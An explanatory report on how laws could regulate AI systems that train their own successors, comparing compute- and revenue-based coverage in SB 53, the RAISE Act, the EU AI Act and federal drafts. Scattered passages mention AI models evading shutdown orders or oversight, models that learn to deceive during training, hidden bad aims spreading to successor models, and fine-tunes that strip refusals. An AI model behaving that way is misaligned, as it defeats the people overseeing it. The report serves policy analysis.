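# Regulating autonomous AI training: rules that bind developers and rules that prohibit the activity

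## The two kinds of rule and the case that separates them

In autonomous AI training, AI systems train other AI systems, including their own successors, with little or no human involvement. Legislators can regulate it in two main ways. A developer-based rule, which economists and lawyers also call entity-based, places duties on a person or company because of what it has built or how large it is. An activity-based rule forbids an act or sets conditions on it, no matter who performs it or which model they use. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on large AI developers, is developer-based, while several American bills and proposals of 2026 would forbid or delay autonomous AI training.

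The difference matters most in a small case. Suppose a researcher at home downloads an AI model published by a company in another country. In the evening she briefly instructs an AI agent (a program in which a model operates a computer by itself) to make the downloaded model better at solving programming problems. The agent repeatedly writes a training recipe, trains the model for a few minutes, tests it, and keeps the new version if its score has gone up. The agent itself runs on the downloaded model, so the best version from one night can do the training the next night.

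Most of this already exists as free software. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a tool that runs on a single graphics processor. According to Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, the human writes only a plain text file of instructions. The agent then rewrites the code that trains a small language model, trains each version for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. It runs about 100 of these experiments a night.

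A law could hold few parties responsible for the model that the researcher finds in the morning. The foreign company did nearly all the work behind it, but may have no office, staff or property in her country, in which case a court there would have nobody to summon and little to seize. If the company also sells services in the country, the government has more leverage because it can set conditions on access to the market. Even then, the company took no part in the overnight training, probably does not know that the researcher exists, and cannot recall files from her disk. No cloud provider rents her the hardware, and whoever wrote the agent software supplied a general tool. That leaves the researcher, a private person whom few people would call an AI developer.

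### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns input into output. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can log what customers do and close their accounts. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open model, and the copies keep working whatever the company later decides. The best open models perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top closed model 3.3% ahead of the top open one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that have published weights, were in the top tier of a leaderboard that ranks models by human votes.

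The researcher's agent does not build a model from nothing. It fine-tunes one, which means that it trains an existing model further, usually with far less computation than the original training took. The common measure of that computation is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. A standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

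where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads text. In many recent models only a fraction of the parameters take part in processing any one token, and N counts only those. The 6 comes from two steps. Running a token through the model costs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change costs about four more.

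Suppose, for illustration, that the foreign model has 10 billion active parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²³ operations. The researcher's agent processes 20 million tokens in a night, in 40 trials of 500,000 tokens each. That takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁷, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a graphics card sustaining 5 × 10¹³ operations a second finishes in under seven hours. The night's trials use one 500,000th of the compute used in the original training.

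A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set this threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The researcher would need about 228,000 years of such nights to reach it if a law counted only her own work.

Counting compute becomes awkward inside a loop. If the agent keeps two of its 40 trials, the surviving version has received 6 × 10¹⁶ operations of fine-tuning, a twentieth of what the night consumed, and a statute would have to specify which figure applies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list similar problems at the scale of large companies: failed runs, restarted runs, and compute used to generate artificial training data. In one example, which bears directly on succession, a developer uses a model above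 the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then trains a new model on that design with compute below the threshold. Should the new model inherit the old one's legal status? They think such questions can be answered, but in many different ways, and that states may well disagree on the answers.

Compute became a regulatory measure when large companies did the large training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) traces its appeal to scaling laws, which let researchers roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources used to train it. Large runs also needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops in 2023, called compute relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and noted that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers. They also expected developers to evade the threshold,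 as some Americans split bank transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. The researcher does not need to evade it, because the exemption for small developers already covers her.

### What makes a training loop autonomous

An autonomous training loop is a process in which an AI system plans, runs and judges the training of a successor model, and the successor can take over the next round, without a human approving each round. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair her training script is not running such a loop, because she still picks the experiment and decides what to do with the result. Karpathy's tool comes closer, since its agent plans, runs and judges the training, but the small model it trains cannot replace the agent. The home researcher's process meets the whole definition. It would not if she did the same fine-tuning with an agent running on another company's model, because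 the fine-tuned model would not take over from the agent, even though it might be identical to the one she has now.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI for the degree of automation, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At AL5, it also finds the problem and decides what work is needed. The home researcher chose the goal herself, so her loop would probably rate below AL5, even though she approves none of its rounds. A legislator who used AL5 as a legal definition could therefore leave her out.

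*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a contrasting case. Agents running on Claude did autonomous research on a fixed question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The research produced a method of supervision rather than a successor to Claude that could run a further round. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

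The same statement helps to explain why legislators have taken an interest. Anthropic uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "We are not there yet". It also reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, and that humans kept a large advantage in choosing goals. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company planned to raise the subject with lawmakers, and that OpenAI had said in December 2025 that self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers did not share information about it. By September Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*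 quotes the company's report that AI systems "have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves". Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reported that, before the end of September, Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist.

Anthropic produced these figures about itself, partly from Slack messages and other internal records. They describe an organisation that runs about 30,000 agents at once, with a monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out. The researcher has one graphics card and no monitor, so the figures give little idea of how far her loop would get.

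### Where the distinction comes from

Financial regulators used both kinds of rule long before anyone applied them to AI. They supervise a bank as a firm, including how much capital it holds and how quickly it could pay its depositors. A government can also limit an activity such as lending, whether the lender is a bank, an insurer or a technology company.

Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, defined the distinction precisely in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. They classify a rule by what the regulator considers when setting its limit. An activity-based limit refers to the activity alone. If mortgage loans are capped at 80% of a property's value, for example, a lender can lend at most $400,000 against a $500,000 house, whatever other business it does. An entity-based limit refers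 to more than one part of a firm's balance sheet. Minimum capital requirements, for example, compare a bank's capital, which is part of its funding, with its risk-weighted assets, which come from its lending. A bank with ample capital can therefore make a mortgage loan that would put a bank with less capital in breach.

Borio and his co-authors do not think either kind of rule is better in general. They recommend activity-based rules when the disruption of an activity is the root of the instability and a regulator can constrain that activity effectively without considering the firm's other functions. Entity-based rules work better against the failure of firms that combine activities. A bank, for example, takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and ties the money up in long loans. The danger comes from combining the two, so separate limits on each would not address it. This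 is why entity-based rules form the core of financial stability regulation. According to the abstract of the full BIS paper, *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (2022), activity-based regulation is justified when an activity can fail even if the firms performing it do not, and entity-based regulation is justified when the failure of firms brings the activity down. Regulators can also use both at once, as they do with loan-to-value caps and bank capital, in what the economists call a belt-and-braces approach.

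In practice, the two kinds of rule are often hard to tell apart. Borio and colleagues observe that loan-to-value caps may apply only to certain types of firm, notably banks, which creates an incentive to move lending to firms outside the rule. An AI statute that prohibited a kind of training only for companies above a certain size would create the same incentive to move that training to smaller companies.

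When technology companies entered finance, some in the industry wanted to replace rules for firms with the principle "same activity, same regulation". In *Fintech regulation* (2021), another BIS paper, Restoy argued for more entity-based rules instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan apply that preference to AI. Their illustrative trigger would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a trigger would need less frequent revision than one based on models, because frontier companies change more slowly than their models do. Rules for companies would also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee, and regulators would not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

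A home researcher falls several orders of magnitude below a $1 billion trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they would still want it for the leading companies. They admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They think strict rules on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination.

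The choice between the two kinds of rule depends heavily on how much compute a dangerous loop needs, which nobody has yet established. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement the pace of progress would depend on the supply of compute or on how fast the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. If the supply of compute is the main constraint, the dangerous loops will run in the data centres of a few large companies, which a developer-based rule can reach. If efficiency gains matter more, the hazard can arise wherever training takes place, even on a private computer at home. The BIS test would then favour an activity-based rule, provided that a regulator can constrain training effectively. That would be harder than regulating an activity in finance such as mortgage lending, because a mortgage involves a borrower, a contract and usually an entry in a land register, and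 a training run on a private computer involves none of them.

An origin-based rule applies to a model based on the country or company it comes from. It could bar the researcher from using the foreign model even if she never trained it, while a neighbour who ran the same overnight loop on a domestic model would be allowed to continue.

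## How developer-based laws decide who is covered

A developer-based rule needs a test for which developers it binds. The American laws and drafts of 2025 and 2026 mostly combine the amount of computation used to train a model with the revenue or spending of the company that trained it. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on computation.

### California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on September 29, 2025. The statute concerns foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that people can adapt them to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that "trained or initiated the training" of such a model. Every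 frontier developer has basic duties, such as publishing a report when it releases a new frontier model. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties and must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

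The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives an idea of the size of model involved. Leading models in early 2025 used around 15 trillion training tokens, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. With that much text, a model reaches the threshold at

N = 10²⁶ / (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹²

or about 1.1 trillion active parameters. Few companies train anything so large. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published a proposal for federal legislation in August 2026, and ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* notes that only the largest training runs of the time reached 10²⁶ operations.

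The definition includes developers that have only begun training, so their duties can start before the model exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) explains that compute is one of the few measures that allow this. A developer can estimate compute while budgeting, but it can test the model's capabilities only after training and learn how widely the model is used only after release. Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047.

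New York's original RAISE Act used a different test. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). At 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If computing became ten times cheaper, the same run would cost $10 million and fall outside the original act, but California's compute threshold would still include it. SB 1047 gained a similar cost condition during its passage, Ball and Ramakrishnan report, after critics predicted that falling prices would push ordinary models over the compute threshold.

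Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced New York's coverage test with California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes two tiers of developer, as in California, and a cap on penalties of $1 million per violation. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and, according to MultiState, applies only to frontier models developed or operated in New York. Because the test now considers the company's revenue instead of the model's training cost, a high-revenue company that uses enough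 compute is covered even if it spends little on training.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models (its term for foundation models) on providers of models that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", as established by evaluations or a European Commission decision. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to qualify unless its provider rebuts the presumption.

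The European figure is a tenth of the American one. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses it at about 110 billion active parameters. The Act has no revenue test, so a small company with one large model has the same status as a very large company. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Annex XIII of the Act lists other grounds the Commission can rely on, including the size of the training data, energy use, results on capability tests, and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below every numerical threshold.

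Compute is formally only one route into the European class. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Nicholas Caputo of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative predicts that compute will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office has too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model, and the compute threshold gives it a clear place to start.

The foreign model on the home researcher's computer took 6 × 10²³ operations to train, about 1/17 of the European threshold and 1/167 of the American one. California's and New York's laws would therefore not cover its publisher, and the model would fall into Europe's systemic-risk class only if the Commission designated it on other grounds.

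### Two federal drafts

Two proposals in the U.S. House of Representatives use similar numbers for different purposes. One is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated June 2, 2026, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It uses California's compute threshold and $500 million line for large developers. It also counts an entity as a frontier developer only if the entity and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

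The floor would exempt some young companies that California's law covers. Suppose a start-up has raised $2 billion from investors, has sold nothing, and has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. In California it is a frontier developer with the basic duties. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft it would have none, even if its model were the most capable in the country. A company that uses AI mainly to build better AI may also have very little revenue.

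Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework, as in California, and hire a licensed outside auditor twice a year. The auditor would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Penalties would run to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The draft would also federalize state laws on AI model development, so its test could displace those of California and New York.

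Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, planned to introduce their AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that it would apply to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop. Those companies would have to build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use those means, for instance if a model evaded a shutdown order or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Fines could reach $20 million a day.

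Lieu's revenue test counts only income from AI, while the Obernolte–Trahan draft counts all revenue. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales that trained a very large model for its own warehouses would be a large frontier developer under the draft but would not be covered by Lieu's bill.

### Duties on AI used inside the company

An autonomous training loop can run for months without the company selling or releasing anything, so these laws affect it only if their duties extend to unreleased models. The Obernolte–Trahan draft requires a developer to publish a report only when it "deploys" a model, which the draft defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that used an unreleased model to train the next one would therefore publish no report about either. However, the company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally and how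 it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act contain comparable duties for large frontier developers.

These duties depend on the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Letting an AI system train its successor does not meet that definition by itself, so a covered company may do so as long as it assesses the risk and follows its own framework.

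ARI proposes that every covered developer file confidential figures each quarter on how far it has automated its AI research, including the share of its computing that goes to autonomous work. Developers would also report whether their human review is meaningful. That depends partly on whether people can step in before an AI system's output enters the next stage of research, and whether the output arrives slowly enough for them to check it. If a loop ran 40 trials overnight with nobody awake, nobody could step in between them.

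| Rule and status | What triggers coverage | Who is bound | Main duties | AI used to develop AI inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California law | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer of the model | Release and incident reports; for large developers, a published framework | Large developers must manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
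| RAISE Act as amended, New York law from January 2027 | California's tests, for models developed or operated in New York | Developer of the model | Close to California's | Close to California's |
| EU AI Act, law | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations, or a Commission decision | Provider of the model | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | No separate duty |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue; heavier duties above $500 million | Developer of the model | As in California, with outside audits of large developers | Large developers must manage catastrophic risk from internal use |
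| AI Kill Switch Act, bill | $500 million in AI revenue; models with $100 million of computing | AI company | Build shutdown controls, obey shutdown orders, report incidents | No separate duty in Politico's account |
| ARI, proposal | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million a year spent on training | Developer of the model | Meet federal safety standards, undergo examination | Quarterly filings on automated AI research |
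| Ball and Ramakrishnan, proposal | Over $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI research | Company or individual | Left open, from disclosure to close supervision | Left open; disclosure of risky internal use is one option |

### The argument for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reach their $1 billion trigger by eliminating two alternatives, rules about how people use AI and rules about models.

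Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a use rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a social media algorithm decides who sees a job advertisement. An employer that posted a vacancy online might therefore have had to write an assessment of the platform. Such a rule imposes paperwork on many people who cannot see inside the system they use. It also comes too late for some dangers. If a model learns to deceive people during training, the flaw exists before anyone uses the model, and users have little chance of finding it.

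These objections do not all apply to a rule against autonomous training, which is activity-based but is not a use rule in their sense. Such a rule would not come too late, since it would take effect at the moment when the flaw might arise. The objection about breadth still applies, because the rule could bind anyone who owns a graphics card.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that rules about models fail because a model can be highly capable while staying below the compute threshold. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) to work through a problem before answering. It did better when it could spend more computation on each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly took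 fewer than 10²⁶ operations. They also ask why a system of several hundred small models working together should count as safer than one large model because each component is below the threshold.

A law could cover developers based on whether their models have dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, rather than on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can yet define or measure such properties well enough. They also think this approach would give companies a reason not to test their models for deception, since finding it would bring them under regulation.

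The remaining option is to regulate the company as a whole. A regulator can approve a drug as a product because manufacturers seldom do anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, whereas a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer is more like the bank, and one of their reasons concerns succession. If a company uses a model with hidden bad aims to build new models, update old ones or monitor its security, the fault can spread to systems that would pass any inspection on their own. A regulator with authority over the whole company can trace the fault from one system to the next.

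Their sample wording counts what a company or individual spent in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend in the current one. Including planned spending avoids a delay in revenue tests, which use last year's accounts and can miss a company that has grown a great deal since. The start-up with $2 billion and no customers would be covered as soon as it planned to spend $1 billion of that in the current year. It would also meet ARI's test if it had spent $100 million on training in the past year.

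No law in force uses a trigger of this kind. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are what Ball and Ramakrishnan call hybrids. They cover a company because of the compute used to train its model, but the duties they impose extend to the company's conduct more widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a hybrid a sensible intermediate step, but note that it keeps the drawbacks of measuring models. A company whose best systems all fall below 10²⁶ operations is not covered, however much it spends.

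They expect some companies to try to evade a spending trigger by dividing research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have remedies for this, such as banking law's tests for common control, and with so few companies at the frontier an attempt would be easy to notice. The drafting still needs care, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft shows. It adds up the revenue of affiliates but defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

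Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic thresholds based on company size because small organisations can build influential and risky models. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even OpenAI and Anthropic are small by some ordinary measures, such as number of employees. A size test could also cover a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A trigger based on AI research spending avoids covering that firm, because its other business does not count. But it still leaves out small developers with influential models, a gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan concede.

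### How capability drifts away from training compute

Every threshold in operations rests on the assumption that a model trained with more computation is more capable. The assumption weakens as researchers find cheaper ways to reach the same result. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / rᵗ

If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of r = 3 each year, a value chosen for illustration, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 2.1 years and 10²⁴ after about 4.2. A law with a fixed threshold would by then miss models as capable as those it first covered.

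A single invention can change the figure faster than a steady rate suggests. In October 2024 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the method behind o1 to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. If that were accurate, a model trained with 10²¹ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶. The home researcher's graphics card could perform 10²¹ operations in about 830 nights. The claim needs heavy discounting because Brown worked for the company that sells the model, and because the method only moves part of the computation from training to use. A home loop that relies on long reasoning has to do that extra computation in every trial.

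The stages after pretraining now take a larger share of training compute, too. When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, the usual view was that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet, used about 99% of training compute. After o1 was released, industry observers estimated that the later stages used 10% to 20%. Those stages include reinforcement learning, which anyone with an open model's weights can apply without repeating the pretraining.

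Caputo argued in January 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits. He cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed with their latest large runs, and an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of usable text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, he describes two ways the industry could develop from there.

In the first case, the leading developers stop making progress. They stop buying up scarce chips, so computing becomes cheaper. Researchers leave to found their own companies, and many more developers reach the level that pretraining alone allows. Regulators can no longer keep a short list of firms to watch. The EU's threshold would also become less useful, because it counts the cumulative compute used to train a model, and a reasoning system gets much of its ability from computation after training.

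In the second, scale matters again because companies use their computing for longer reasoning, generating artificial training data and automated research. These uses produce a fairly steady supply of new ideas, so the firms with the most computers stay ahead. This strengthens the case for rules on large developers.

At the frontier, events since then fit the second account better. ARI, writing in August 2026, described two years of rapid advance and risks concentrated in a handful of well-resourced developers. Behind the frontier, the evidence points towards the first account. Caputo estimated that other groups, including open-source developers, take between a few months and a few years to match a leading model, and DeepSeek reproduced o1's approach within months. In Stanford HAI's comparison for March 2026, open models were also close behind. During this delay, while only covered companies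 have a capability, a developer-based law can govern how they use it. Once a comparable model is available to download, someone the law doesn't cover can start from its weights and pay only for fine-tuning.

### Updating the threshold

The usual reply is that legislators can change the number. The Commission must keep the European criteria up to date. ARI would have the regulator review its compute threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities. Under the Obernolte–Trahan draft, the director of a federal AI centre would recommend new definitions to Congress every year from January 2028. Congress would still have to pass them, and the section would expire three years after enactment. If the draft became law at the end of 2026, only two rounds of recommendations would be due before the section expired.

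A regulator updating the threshold must also decide whether to raise or lower it. To keep the law focused on the few most advanced developers, the regulator has to raise it as training runs grow. ARI wants reviews that keep coverage on the frontier, which suits a law about large companies but leaves less advanced developers uncovered. If the law is instead meant to target a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as that capability takes less compute to develop. This covers more and smaller developers each year, and so gives up the exemption for small developers that made compute attractive as a measure.

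Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators be able to replace the metric as well as adjust its threshold. They would use compute, if at all, mainly as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. They also warn against letting companies decide alone whether a law applies to them, since an earlier New York policy on AI failed in part because so many companies concluded that they were not covered. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, but outsiders can check training compute only if someone monitors the data centres.

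The other reply is that large developers remain the right target even if the measure is crude. ARI points to evidence that models used internally can become dangerously capable before the public has access to them. If so, the first people able to run a dangerous training loop will work at a covered company, and a developer-based law will apply to them when it matters most. This argument is strong while a capability is new, but it weakens each month after comparable weights appear online, and changing the threshold would not fix this. To cover one night of the home researcher's training, a legislator would have to set the threshold near 10¹⁸ operations. At the price implied by New York's original test, that is about a dollar's worth of computing, so the law would cover almost anyone who fine-tunes a language model.

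## When modifying a model makes someone its developer

A fine-tuned model contains the work of at least two parties, the publisher that trained the original and the person who trained it further, so a law with a compute threshold needs a rule about whose computation counts. Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and someone else fine-tunes it with 10¹⁸. The fine-tuned model is at twice California's threshold if the law counts all the computation that went into the weights, but at a hundred-millionth of the threshold if it counts only the fine-tuning. The first method would make anyone who fine-tunes a large enough model a regulated developer. Under the second, a company could add the last and most dangerous part of the training to another company's nearly finished model without being regulated as its developer.

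### The European one-third rule

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" for such a change, the Commission uses the inequality

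C(mod) > C(orig) / 3

where C(mod) is the training compute used for the modification and C(orig) is the training compute of the original model. Put another way, the modifier must have supplied more than a quarter of the combined total.

The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D shows why. If the modifier trains all the parameters in the ordinary way, both sides of the inequality contain 6 × N, which cancels, leaving

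D(mod) > D(orig) / 3

so the rule really measures how much data the modifier used. Someone who fine-tunes a model that was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens would need more than 5 trillion of their own. An earlier draft was much stricter. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*, it set a fixed figure of about 3 × 10²¹ operations. On a model with 32 billion active parameters, a modifier would have reached that after roughly 17 billion tokens.

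The criterion uses compute as a proxy for how much a model has changed, and it can be a poor one. A fine-tune that removes a model's refusals could alter its risk considerably with very little data. The standard's wording allows the Commission to treat the person responsible as a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. Neither document binds the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking.

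A fixed threshold applies if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², because the Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose once its training compute passes 10²³.

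The fallback usually treats the original as the smallest model in its class. If a model below the systemic-risk class took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a modifier who knows this can use up to 10²⁴ operations before becoming a provider. A modifier who has no way of finding out becomes a provider at a thirtieth of that. If the Commission has designated a model as a systemic risk despite its low compute, the fallback can exceed a third of the compute used to train the original, so a modifier who doesn't know that figure can use more than one who does.

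Most modifiers who count as providers have fairly light duties. They must document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but only for the changes they made and the data they added. A modifier outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Those who release the modified model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation and representation duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to carry it too. Whatever the licence, its new provider must then notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models, including securing the model against theft. The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

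Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if they place it on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Someone who keeps a modified model at home is not a provider, however much compute they used. A company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. That wording might cover an unreleased model that trains the models a company sells, but none of the guidelines' examples is about such a case.

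### California's count and California's developer

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is cumulative. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A frontier developer is someone who has trained such a model or begun to. Read alone, this definition might cover an outsider who fine-tunes the model with 10¹⁸ operations, since fine-tuning is a form of training.

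To be a frontier developer, a person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that this covers only computation the person performs or pays for, and the stranger's does not meet the threshold. On that reading, a small fine-tune of a very large model creates no new frontier developer in California. A lawyer could argue, however, that the stranger "uses" the publisher's computation whenever she builds on its weights.

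Under the two definitions, a frontier model can also have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model, yet neither company has used 10²⁶ operations. The first company would be covered if it had done all the training itself. The one-third rule would not cover the second company, because it used only 22% of the original compute. The legislature will have regular chances to close the gap. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions.

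### The thresholds in SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier tried to regulate fine-tuners directly in SB 1047, which was vetoed. An early version of the bill used a compute ratio, like the later European rule. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, describes a threshold of a quarter of the original model's compute. That version would also have required the original developer to give fine-tuners the information they needed to apply the test.

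Later versions replaced the ratio with a fixed amount. In the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if it met three conditions:

- the original was itself a covered model, which generally meant more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs;
- the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations;
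- the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, had no cost condition for fine-tuning. New York's original act implied a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, which puts the cost of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at $30 million. The $10 million condition would therefore have made no difference until the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

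A fixed amount is easier to apply than a ratio because the fine-tuner doesn't need to know how much compute the publisher used. A ratio also sets a higher threshold for models trained with more compute. For an original trained with 10²⁷ operations, a quarter is 2.5 × 10²⁶, more than eight times SB 1047's fixed figure.

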